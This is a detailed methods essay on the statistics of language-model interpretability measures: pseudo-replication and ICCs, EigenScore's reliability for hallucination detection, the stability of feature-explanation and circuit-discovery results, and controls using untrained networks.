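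Repeated prompts don't matter if the claim is about the average over those ten prompts, because each trial is an independent draw from the set. If the claim is about reasoning prompts in general, the design effect applies. Each trial has a one in ten chance of sharing its prompt with any one of the 14 others in its condition, so on average it shares its prompt with 1.4 of them. The design effect is therefore about 1 + 1.4 × ICC, or 2.1 if the ICC were 0.80. That would reduce t = 4.98 to about 3.4, which is still significant, and the true reduction is probably smaller because the high-temperature trials used the same ten prompts.

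So pseudo-replication alone would not overturn the one clear result. But that result comes from comparing ordinary text with text sampled at a temperature of 2.5, so it may have little to do with reasoning. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that their conditions combine several factors and suggest that future studies match the randomness of the output across conditions.

Ugail and Howard damaged layers 20 to 23 but recorded activations from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, which later layers cannot affect within a forward pass. Any effect of the damage on Ψ′ must therefore have come through the different text that the damaged models wrote. If Ugail and Howard had run the same saved text through the intact and damaged models, the recorded activations would have been the same apart from rounding.

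The abstract describes the results as robust to random seeds, but the seeds selected different coordinates from the same 75 recordings. This check shows that the choice of coordinates matters little, but it doesn't test whether 75 new texts would give the same result.

### A hardware signal and 160 trials per condition

Salvi and Wolfson (2026), in *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness*, measured the spectral entropy of processor throttling, not of activations. A processor throttles, or slows down some of its cores, when it approaches its temperature or power limit. They ran Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 70B on ordinary processors and recorded the amount of throttling every millisecond. They reasoned that a signal the model cannot control, but that emotional content changes, would be a machine counterpart of the brain signals associated with consciousness. They do not claim to have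 shown that the model is conscious.

Salvi and Wolfson used the chatbots Grok and ChatGPT to generate 20 emotional prompts, such as a second-person account of an industrial accident, and 20 neutral ones, such as a description of filing a tax return, and then reviewed the texts by hand. In each of eight runs, the model processed all 20 prompts of one condition and, after the machine rebooted, the other 20. Each of the 40 trials in a run generated 50 tokens and produced one throttling series. They summarised each series with five features, including the signal-processing version of spectral entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

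They then pooled the trials, giving 160 per condition. For the 70B model, spectral entropy was higher for emotional prompts, with a corrected p-value below 0.001. Three other features also differed significantly in the 70B model, but none did in the 7B model.

Before testing a feature, they required the difference between conditions to go in the same direction in at least six of the eight runs. This filter is weak, because a feature with no real difference passes it 29 per cent of the time. For such a feature, each run is like a coin toss, and of the 256 possible sequences of eight tosses, 37 have at least six heads and 37 have at least six tails.

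Even this figure assumes that chance differences are new in each run, but all eight runs used the same 40 prompts. If the emotional prompts happen to cause more irregular throttling for a reason unrelated to emotion, they will probably do so every time. With the ICC of 0.80 from the constructed study, about four in five features would pass even if the two kinds of prompt did not differ in general.

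Each prompt contributes eight trials to the pooled test, so the design effect is roughly 1 + 7 × ICC. Salvi and Wolfson do not report an ICC. By this approximation, spectral entropy would no longer be significant after correction if its ICC were above about 0.27, and none of the four features would be significant if their ICCs were above 0.38.

Trials from the same run may also resemble each other because they follow the same reboot. If each run counts as one observation, there are eight comparisons, seven of which favoured the emotional prompts for spectral entropy. A sign test on these gives p = 0.07.

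In a separate experiment, Salvi and Wolfson did treat each whole session as the unit of analysis. They collected 20 new sessions in which the 70B model processed all 20 prompts of a condition without resets, so each session gave one value per condition and feature.

| Feature | Pooled trials: higher for | Pooled trials: corrected p | Whole sessions: higher for | Whole sessions: d | Whole sessions: corrected p |
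| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral entropy | Emotional | < 0.001 | Emotional | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Slope | Neutral | < 0.001 | Neutral | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Variance | Neutral | < 0.001 | Emotional | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | Emotional | 0.001 | Emotional | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Average throttling rate | Not tested | – | Emotional | 0.81 | 0.018 |

The p-values for whole sessions come from the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks. A t-test gave 0.295 for spectral entropy and 0.073 for the average rate.

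No feature was significant in both analyses. Salvi and Wolfson regard the two sets of results as different views of one phenomenon, and the effect on spectral entropy did have the same direction in both. That effect was not small either, since d = 0.62 gives t = 2.0 with 20 values per condition and would give t = 5.5 with 160. The new sessions also followed a different procedure and are not a re-analysis of the pooled data, so the loss of significance doesn't show that the pooled result was false.

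Using the session as the unit accounts for the trials' shared machine state, but not for the reuse of prompts. All 20 sessions used the same two lists, so the significant difference in throttling rate is evidence that these lists load the processor differently. Salvi and Wolfson matched the lists for length, but the emotional prompts also had a more varied vocabulary, and the paper names syntax, tense and narrative person as further possible explanations. One control they propose is to add an instruction before each emotional prompt to copy the passage word for word. If the throttling pattern stayed the same, the words themselves would be enough to explain it.

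### Making the prompt the unit

The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each prompt and analyse the averages. In the constructed study, the researcher would compare 20 emotional averages with 20 neutral ones using a t-test with 38 degrees of freedom, and get the correct standard error of 0.097 without knowing the ICC. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives equivalent advice for model evaluations, recommending that standard errors be calculated from the average score on each question. In activation research, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) also uses the prompt as the unit of analysis, because treating several generations of one prompt as independent would inflate every sample size.

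The alternative is a mixed-effects model, which keeps every run:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + βxᵢ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

This is the variance model from the constructed study with one extra term. xᵢ is 1 for an emotional prompt and 0 for a neutral one, so β is the difference between conditions. The prompt term aᵢ is a random effect, so the model treats the prompts as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. In R's lme4 package, the formula is `entropy ~ condition + (1 | prompt)`.

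Averaging the runs for each prompt gives the same answer as a mixed-effects model when every prompt has the same number of runs. McNabb and Murayama (2021), in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, argue on this basis that averaging is often good enough. They also object that software often fails to fit mixed-effects models properly. Bloom, Thieu and Bolger (2022), in *Commentary on Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data*, reply that Bayesian versions largely avoid such failures.

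Mixed-effects models are more useful when the numbers of runs differ, as they would in Ugail and Howard's data. Suppose one prompt came up four times and another once. With the constructed study's variances, the four-run average has a variance of 0.096 and the single run has a variance of 0.1125, so the two prompts should get nearly equal weight. A plain average over trials would give the first prompt four times the weight of the second.

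These models can also include more than one random effect. Salvi and Wolfson's pooled trials share both prompts and reboots, so a model of them would need a term for each. Lin gives R code for a similar design, with random effects for session and item. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) bases the choice of terms on what a researcher wants to generalise to. It treats items and prompt wordings as random because others could have been used, and the language model and temperature as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately.

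The bootstrap over whole prompts also works for a difference between conditions. Statisticians call it a cluster bootstrap, where each prompt and its runs form one cluster. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses this method for 100 prompts with 100 generations each. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies probes to activations and resamples whole scenarios, because several probes and paraphrases share one scenario and one recorded state.

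None of these methods makes up for having too few prompts. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give 5 per cent false positives can give 8 to 12 per cent. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) analysed 1,680 generations but only 20 items, and calls its borderline results fragile for that reason. When there are fewer than about 20 clusters, Lin advises checking the results with corrected standard errors or a special form of the bootstrap.

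If the researcher in the constructed study can do 100 runs per condition, she should therefore use a different prompt for each run. With 100 emotional and 100 neutral prompts, each run once, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.1125/100) = 0.047 nats, and the gap of 0.10 nats would be significant.

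## Run-to-run spread used as the signal: EigenScore

In the constructed study, differences between runs of the same prompt were error because the researcher wanted to compare the average spectral entropy of two kinds of prompt. Other researchers measure those differences to detect hallucinations. A model's sampled answers to a question should mostly agree if it has learned the answer, and should vary if it is making one up. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea with EigenScore, which measures how far apart the answers are in the model's activations.

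### From ten answers to one score

Chen and colleagues sample K answers to a question, normally ten at a temperature of 0.5. For each answer, they take the activation of the last token at the middle layer. They then compute a K-by-K covariance matrix Σ, with one row and one column per answer, and the score

E = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI)

Here I is the identity matrix and α is 0.001. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so E is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues after adding α to each. Without α, a single zero eigenvalue would make the score minus infinity. For normally distributed activations, the log determinant equals the distribution's entropy apart from constants, which is why Chen and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of uncertainty.

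Suppose a model gives four identical answers. After subtracting the average answer, nothing is left, so all four eigenvalues are 0 and the score is ln 0.001 = −6.91. If the answers differ and the eigenvalues are 1.0, 0.2, 0 and 0, the score is

(ln 1.001 + ln 0.201 + 2 ln 0.001)/4 = (0.001 − 1.604 − 13.816)/4 = −3.85

EigenScore is much more sensitive to changes in small eigenvalues than in large ones. Doubling the first eigenvalue from 1.0 to 2.0 raises the score by only 0.17, while raising the third from 0 to 0.01 raises it by 0.60. Unlike spectral entropy, EigenScore also depends on the size of the activations. Doubling every activation would raise the score from −3.85 to −3.16, so a threshold chosen for one model or layer does not suit another.

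The formula in *INSIDE* differs slightly from this example. It subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own coordinates, so ten identical answers still produce one large eigenvalue. The published scores are also consistent with base-10 logarithms. In one of the paper's cases, ten identical answers have one eigenvalue of 5.2 and nine of 0.001, which gives a score of (0.72 − 27)/10 = −2.63.

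### Mostly a count of different answers

Chen and colleagues list the sampled answers and eigenvalues for eleven questions put to LLaMA-7B, an early open model. They classify a score above −1.74 as a hallucination. The paper does not include the table's second column, which counts the distinct text strings among the ten answers to each question, so "1969" and "in 1969" count as two.

| Question about | Different answers out of ten | EigenScore | Model's answer |
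| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electors of the Holy Roman Empire | 1 | −2.63 | Correct |
| Most Stanley Cups | 1 | −2.63 | Wrong |
| Substitute goods | 2 | −2.40 | Correct |
| US independence | 3 | −2.23 | Correct |
| "Have you no sense of decency" | 5 | −1.85 | Correct |
| The motor cortex | 5 | −1.69 | Wrong |
| A misquoted poem | 6 | −1.61 | Wrong |
| The end of Latin mass | 6 | −1.59 | Wrong |
| A book series | 6 | −1.41 | Wrong |
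| Iron absorption | 7 | −1.40 | Wrong |
| The Highway of Heroes | 9 | −1.05 | Wrong |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.99, and each additional different answer raises the score by 0.20 to 0.24. Because of the logarithm and the small α, a repeated answer contributes −3 to the sum, while a different one usually contributes between −2 and 0. The score therefore depends more on whether answers differ than on how much. Chen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and the answers are short. With long answers, every text would be different and the score would depend on the distances between them.

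The one mistake in the table is on the Stanley Cup question, where the model answered "the detroit red wings" ten times. No measure of spread can catch a wrong answer that the model always gives. Chen and colleagues try to reduce such cases by clipping the most extreme activation values, which raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points.

### How well it detects hallucinations

In the original tests on three models and four question-answering datasets, EigenScore's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.84. It was usually higher than that of simpler methods, including one that compares the wording of the answers. Later evaluations were less favourable.

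| Evaluation | K and temperature | How answers were labelled | EigenScore AUROC | Trained probe AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | 10, 0.5 | Similarity to a reference answer | 0.77–0.84 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 10, 1.0 | Word overlap | 0.75–0.77 | – |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | 10, 1.0 | Word overlap | 0.76 and 0.82 | – |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | 10, 1.0 | Language model as judge | 0.69 and 0.66 | – |
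| Li and colleagues, question answering | 5, 1.0 | Language model as judge | 0.59–0.64 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Aiersilan | 10, 0.7 | Supplied by the benchmark | 0.43–0.53 | 0.90–1.00 |

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed replacing EigenScore with the effective rank of the sampled answers' activations. This method had a higher average AUROC on all three models, but only by 0.002 to 0.006. The paper's main comparison gives one figure per method and dataset, so a second set of sampled answers might reverse the ranking.

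*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that the correctness labels matter much more than such differences. Many evaluations count an answer as correct if enough of its words overlap with a reference answer. When the paper used a language model's judgements instead, EigenScore's AUROC on one dataset fell from 0.816 to 0.686 for a Llama model and from 0.873 to 0.669 for a Mistral model. The language model's labels are probably more accurate, since they agreed with human raters on 200 answers much more often than the overlap labels did. However, that sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed. The paper also found that the average and standard deviation of answer length could match or beat more sophisticated detectors.

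Putting five example answers in the prompt raised EigenScore's average AUROC under the judge from 0.69 to 0.75 for Llama and from 0.66 to 0.69 for Mistral. One likely reason is that the examples made the answers more uniform in format, leaving fewer differences like the one between "1969" and "in 1969".

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, June 2026) compared EigenScore with linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and weights compressed to 4 bits. A probe needs one pass through the model, while EigenScore needs ten generated answers. Across four datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 1.000 for the probes and from 0.433 to 0.529 for EigenScore.

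This gap is very weak evidence about EigenScore. The benchmarks supply a true and a false answer to the same question, and the probe reads the supplied answer. EigenScore is computed from ten new answers to the question alone, so it cannot depend on which supplied answer is being tested, and its expected AUROC is 0.5. Aiersilan attributes the result to this test design. The probe figures are also slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer had the highest AUROC.

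In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer comparison, in which every method judges answers that the model itself wrote. On question answering, a trained probe beat EigenScore by 12 to 22 percentage points on all four models. The probe was trained on labelled examples from each dataset, while EigenScore needs none. Li and colleagues also used only five samples per question and averaged the activations over the answer's tokens, although Chen and colleagues had found that the last token works better.

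EigenScore beat the probe in a few other cases, such as mathematics on Qwen3-14B (0.82 against 0.77) and code on both Llama models (by 1 and 4 points). Li and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so we can't tell whether these leads would hold with a new set of samples.

### Would a second set of answers give the same score?

No published study seems to have computed EigenScore twice for the same questions from separate sets of answers. Chen and colleagues varied the number of answers per question (K) from 5 to 40 and found that AUROC rose until K was about 15, then levelled off. AUROC fell sharply at sampling temperatures above 1.

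Studies of semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' shares, found a similar pattern for K. In *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), the gains level off at about 15 samples. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), going from 10 samples to 30 raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03, while lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced it by up to 0.09.

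These results are indirect evidence that scores from five or ten answers are noisy, because noise is one reason more samples would improve the ranking of questions. They do not measure how much one question's score would change from run to run. As in Khatri's probe experiments, AUROC can stay the same while many individual verdicts change.

The cases from *INSIDE* allow a rough estimate of how much the score varies between sets of answers. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 60 per cent of the time and a new one the rest of the time. A set of ten then contains four new answers on average, with a standard deviation of 1.55. Each new answer adds about 0.22 to the score, so the score would have a standard deviation of about 0.34 between sets, which is large compared with the range of 1.58 in the table. If five new answers are enough to exceed the threshold, the detector will flag the question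 in 37 per cent of sets, and two sets will disagree 46 per cent of the time.

Consistent answers are also weaker evidence than they look. If a model gives the same answer ten times, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the probability of a different answer is still 26 per cent.

Changing K changes the score even if the model's behaviour stays the same. The ten answers about US independence consisted of three different strings and scored −2.23. If 20 samples contained the same three strings in the same proportions, the three eigenvalues above the floor would double, but the other 17 would be at the floor of 0.001, and the score would be −2.57. A threshold set with ten answers is therefore wrong for 20.

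An alternative is the average distance between all pairs of answers, which has the same expected value for any number of answers K. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (Ding, Hu and Fan, 2026) uses a measure of this kind, where the distance is the cost of moving one answer's token vectors onto another's.

Temperature has a similar effect. With the three candidate tokens from the first section, ten one-token answers would include an average of 2.5 different tokens at a temperature of 1 and 1.9 at 0.5. That difference alone would change the score by roughly 0.15. The best temperature also depends on the use. *Generation Space Size* (2025) uses EigenScore to measure how open-ended a prompt is, and found that it worked best at a temperature of 1.0.

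Rounding should matter much less. With ten identical answers, each vector contributes about 0.52 to the large eigenvalue. If rounding shifted the vectors by 1 per cent, as in Khatri's bfloat16 measurements, it would add only about 0.00005 to eigenvalues that α has already raised to 0.001, so it would have a visible effect only if it changed a word.

A direct test would take little compute. A researcher could sample 40 answers to each of 200 questions, divide each question's answers into four sets of ten and score each set. The scores would give an ICC, a standard error of measurement and the share of questions whose verdict changes between sets. The researcher could also regroup the same answers into eight sets of five or two sets of 20, and repeat the sampling at another temperature to see how far the scores shift. The ICC might be high because easy and hard questions have very different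 scores, so the researcher should report the changed verdicts separately for questions near the threshold.

The sets of answers must not overlap. An ordinary bootstrap over the ten answers would not work, because it creates duplicates that look like agreement and lower the score.

Aiersilan's data may already contain a small retest. If both items in every true-false pair had the same EigenScore, a dataset of complete pairs would give an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but none of the twelve values equals 0.5. Either some pairs were incomplete, or the two items in a pair were scored from separate sets of ten answers, which would make their scores a test and a retest of the same question.

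### The noise floor of a spread

Sampling noise is error when a researcher compares the average activations of two conditions, but it is what she wants to measure when she asks whether a model's activations vary more from run to run in one of them. She still has to estimate the size of that noise from a sample of runs, and estimating a spread well takes more runs than estimating an average.

*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) fitted a distribution to the output lengths from 100 generations for each of 1,000 prompts, then repeated the fit with fewer generations. A few were enough to locate the distribution's centre, but estimating its width took more, and the paper settled on 20 per prompt.

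In the constructed study, one prompt's five runs had a standard deviation of 0.15 nats. The table shows the 95 per cent interval around that figure for different numbers of runs. The last column shows how many times larger one prompt's standard deviation must be than another's for the difference to be significant, assuming normally distributed values.

| Runs per prompt | 95% interval for the standard deviation (nats) | Ratio needed between two prompts |
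| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.09–0.43 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.10–0.27 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.11–0.22 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.13–0.19 | 1.3 |

Semantic entropy has the same small-sample bias as spectral entropy. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that semantic entropy is lower at the usual sample sizes than at 100 answers per question, so the model looks more certain than it is.

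When only one set of runs is available, the jackknife gives a rough standard error for a spread. The researcher leaves out one run at a time, recomputes the measure and sees how much it changes. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used the jackknife on the average dissimilarity between six independent conversations among models, and the standard error fell as the number of conversations rose from three to six. The method fails when all the answers agree. Leaving out one of ten identical answers hardly changes EigenScore, so the jackknife would give a standard error close to zero even for a question that might get a different answer a quarter of the time.

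The researcher can compare the spread in two conditions by computing one standard deviation per prompt and analysing these values as she would the prompt averages. With five runs, each standard deviation will be noisy, but the noise averages out over many prompts.

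## Measures that include a fitted analysis: feature explanations and circuits

Many internal measures depend on something the researcher first has to fit or search for, such as a probe, a written description of what a direction in the activations responds to, or a list of the components behind a behaviour. Two researchers with the same activations can get different values because their fits differ. By contrast, spectral entropy and EigenScore are fixed formulas, so the same activations and settings give the same value.

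A retest that reuses the first fit misses this variation. Suppose the researcher in the constructed study used a probe score with the same variances as her spectral entropy, 0.09 between prompts and 0.0225 between runs. If retraining the probe also moved each prompt's score by a random amount with a variance of 0.0225, the ICC would be 0.09/0.135 = 0.67 instead of 0.80. She would get 0.67 only if she retrained the probe for every repeat.

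### Scoring the description of a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. To identify the concept, they show a language model, the explainer, about ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ask for a description. Another language model, the scorer, uses the description to predict how the feature behaves on a set of texts. Researchers compare autoencoder designs by how accurate these predictions are.

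*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* examines four such scores for features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B:

- **Simulation:** The scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates, and the score is the correlation with the actual activations.
- **Detection:** The scorer separates ten texts that activate the feature from ten that don't, and the score is the AUROC.
- **Fuzzing:** The scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature. The score is again an AUROC.
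- **Purity:** The scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept. The score is high if the texts that express it are also the ones that activate the feature most.

Each experiment varied one of four steps and held the others fixed. The experiments compared four text collections (including Wikipedia and computer code), five random sets of ten example texts drawn from the 100 that activate the feature most, two explainer models, and four wordings of the description (the original and three paraphrases). In the ICCs below, features take the place of prompts.

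| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text collection | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Text collection | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw of examples | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
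| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Paraphrasing a feature's description had little effect on its simulation and detection scores, but drawing new examples left almost no agreement on which features scored well. On both measures, the overlap between the ten best features from two draws was about one to two times what chance would predict.

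In a separate breakdown of the variance, the draw accounts for the largest share for simulation (50 per cent for Pythia and 47 for Apertus) and purity (63 and 62 per cent), while the text collection accounts for the largest share for detection (60 and 46 per cent). The autoencoder's design accounts for at most 3 per cent, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounts for 15. These figures are rough. The paper's text gives 59 per cent where its table has 50, and the shares add up to about 100 per cent without the stable differences between features, so they are not shares of all the variation.

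A low ICC across text collections may reflect differences between the collections rather than a fault in the score. A feature that responds to legal language will have few good examples in computer code, so its score should change. The paper argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because agreement was also poor between two collections of general text.

Fuzzing's low ICCs are probably due to near-chance scoring, which is a simpler explanation than the paper's, sensitivity to wording. The average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Random guessing on ten correct and ten incorrect examples would give scores with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the observed standard deviation in the paraphrase experiment was 0.09 to 0.11. There may have been hardly any real differences between features, which would make the ICC low.

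### Shifts between draws, and the form of the ICC

The paper concludes that average scores are stable and hide the instability of individual features. That is true of most of the experiments, but average simulation scores varied widely across the five draws. They were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Random draws for more than 150 features should give nearly equal averages, and two unrelated models should not show the same pattern, so something about each draw must have affected all the features together. A shared random seed may have picked the same positions from every feature's list of 100 texts.

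The paper uses ICC(1,1) for the draws, which suits interchangeable repeats, but these draws were more like the sessions before and after a software update in the constructed study. ICC(1,1) counts a shift shared by all features as noise, which can push the estimate below zero. ICC(3,1) excludes such shifts and can be estimated from the published averages, standard deviations and ICCs. For simulation it is about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, so agreement between draws is still very poor.

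For the other three experiments, the paper reports ICC(2,1) but describes it as a two-way mixed model with fixed conditions, which is ICC(3,1) in the standard notation. The mislabelling makes little difference here because the variation in average simulation scores across the text collections, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 on Pythia, is only about 3 per cent of the total variance.

Comparing the descriptions does not reveal the problem either. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions of algebraic equations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time.

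### Searching for a circuit

A circuit is the part of a model responsible for one behaviour. In a common test case, the model has to complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Ben had lunch, Ben gave the bill to" with "Anna". Researchers treat the model as a network of components joined by connections, or edges, and look for the few edges that matter for this task.

To score an edge, researchers run the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted one, for example with different names. They then replace the edge's value in the original run with its value from the corrupted run and measure how much the output changes. They average this score over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest effects. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so most researchers estimate the scores from gradients instead of replacing each edge's value in turn.

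In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) computed exact edge scores for GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was typically about half the edge's average score. With gradient estimates of the scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

With a standard deviation of half the average, the standard error over 100 prompts is 5 per cent of the average, so this variation is manageable if researchers only want averages. But a circuit depends on which edges pass a cut-off, and small errors can add or remove edges near it.

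### Resampling the prompts

To measure how much circuits change, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement and repeated the whole circuit search on each. They did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple language tasks. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one.

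| How the prompts changed | Average Jaccard index | Answers that differ from the full model's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resampling with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two 20-edge circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.56 share about 14 edges. Méloux and colleagues interpret the higher values for new datasets and paraphrases as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. However, resampling one dataset should change the average scores about as much as collecting a new dataset of the same size, so the rows may differ in other ways. For example, the paraphrase row leaves out one of the three tasks.

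Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. On a task where the model completes a range of years, seven configurations gave circuits whose overlap with the most typical circuit was as low as 0.09. Six of the seven circuits were about equally good, giving a different answer from the full model 19 or 20 per cent of the time. On the other two tasks, every circuit gave a different answer from the model at least 69 per cent of the time. None of those circuits explained the behaviour well, so their instability is less surprising.

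Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of 20 edges would need to share about 18. They describe the threshold as tentative, and their own average under resampling was well below it. A fixed threshold ignores circuit size. Two random sets of 10,000 edges from GPT-2 small would have an index of about 0.18, while two random sets of 20 would have an index close to zero. The index also gives every edge equal weight, so a circuit with a stable core and changing minor edges could fall below the threshold. Reporting how often each edge appears across the resamples would show whether a circuit has such a core.

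### Thousands of defensible analyses

Resampling shows how much results vary when one analyst repeats the same search. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts who made different reasonable choices would reach the same conclusion. The EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, motivated the question.

Before running the main experiment, Mahale planned a grid of choices, including how to corrupt the prompt, how to score edges and how large a circuit to accept. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale ran the grid on GPT-2 small, using the task of choosing the right name. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and how many components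 it involves.

The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04, and the statements disagreed for 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common statement, which 41 per cent of the circuits supported, placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common, with 28 per cent, placed it in late layers.

Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among pairs of circuits of equal size, 27 per cent led to different statements, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes. But the circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 edges all led to the same statement, as did random circuits of those sizes. Without these large circuits, the 27 per cent rises to about 45 per cent.

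Fixing the random seed, which chooses the prompts, lowered the overall disagreement only from 73.2 to 73.1 per cent. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, lowered it to 59.4 per cent. A researcher who reruns one analysis with new seeds will therefore miss most of the disagreement between analysts. The choice of prompts may still matter, because the other choices were still varying and could produce disagreement by themselves.

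Some of these disagreements are not errors, because different ways of corrupting a prompt test different things about the model and their results may properly differ. Another objection is that structurally different circuits can carry out the same computation. Mahale responds that the circuits succeeded on the same examples barely more often than their accuracy would predict, with an overall kappa of 0.015. This evidence is weak for the smallest circuits, which were right only about half the time. The largest circuits agreed on 92 per cent of examples, so in practice they were largely interchangeable.

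The study covers one model and one task, and more than half the combinations produced no circuit. Mahale has preregistered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M, including criteria for what would count against the original result.

### Untrained networks as a control

Even a finding that holds up with new prompts and new analysts may not reflect anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

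A network with random weights has learned nothing, but probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches can all produce plausible findings from one. These findings can also be perfectly repeatable, because the same text gives the same activations when the weights and configuration are fixed. If an untrained model yields the same finding as a trained one, repeating the analysis shows that the finding is stable but not that the researcher's interpretation is correct.

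The proposed control repeats the full analysis on B networks with the same architecture and new random weights. If T is the result of interest, such as a probe's accuracy, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with a result of at least T)/(B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The only training needed is refitting the probe or other analysis on each network.

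The paper applies this test to probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. At every layer, the probes did far better than guessing but not significantly better than probes trained on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. A random network's activations still contain information about the words in a review, so a probe can learn that certain words go with bad reviews.

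A weaker form of randomisation, which keeps a model's token embeddings and randomises only its layers, can show where information comes from. In Pythia-160M, a probe predicted the locations of places from the token embeddings of their names with an R² of about 0.45. With the layers randomised, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The probe did significantly better there with the trained layers, so they added some information about location, though much of it was already in the embeddings.

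### Spectral entropy in an untrained model

The control in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* can easily be applied to spectral entropy, which the paper doesn't cover. In the constructed study, answers to emotional prompts had spectral entropy 0.10 nats higher than answers to neutral ones. The researcher would randomly initialise the same architecture 100 times, pass all the saved answers through each network and compute the gap. She should reuse the saved answers because an untrained model would generate random tokens. If 40 of the 100 networks showed a gap at least as large, the p-value would be 41/101 = 0.41.

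Even in an untrained network, a text that repeats a few words tends to produce similar activations for many tokens, which lowers its spectral entropy. The emotional prompts in Salvi and Wolfson's study had a more varied vocabulary than the neutral ones, which could raise their spectral entropy even if the model had no understanding of emotion. The gap in entropy between the two sets of prompts would still be real, but the likely explanation would be the words in the texts rather than what the model had learned about them.

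Untrained networks may also give entropies in a different range, so a gap of 0.10 nats may not mean the same thing in trained and untrained networks. Dividing each network's gap by its standard deviation between prompt averages makes the gaps comparable. In the constructed study this gives 0.10/0.307 = 0.33. An untrained network with a gap of 0.02 nats and a standard deviation of 0.05 would have a larger standardised gap, 0.40.

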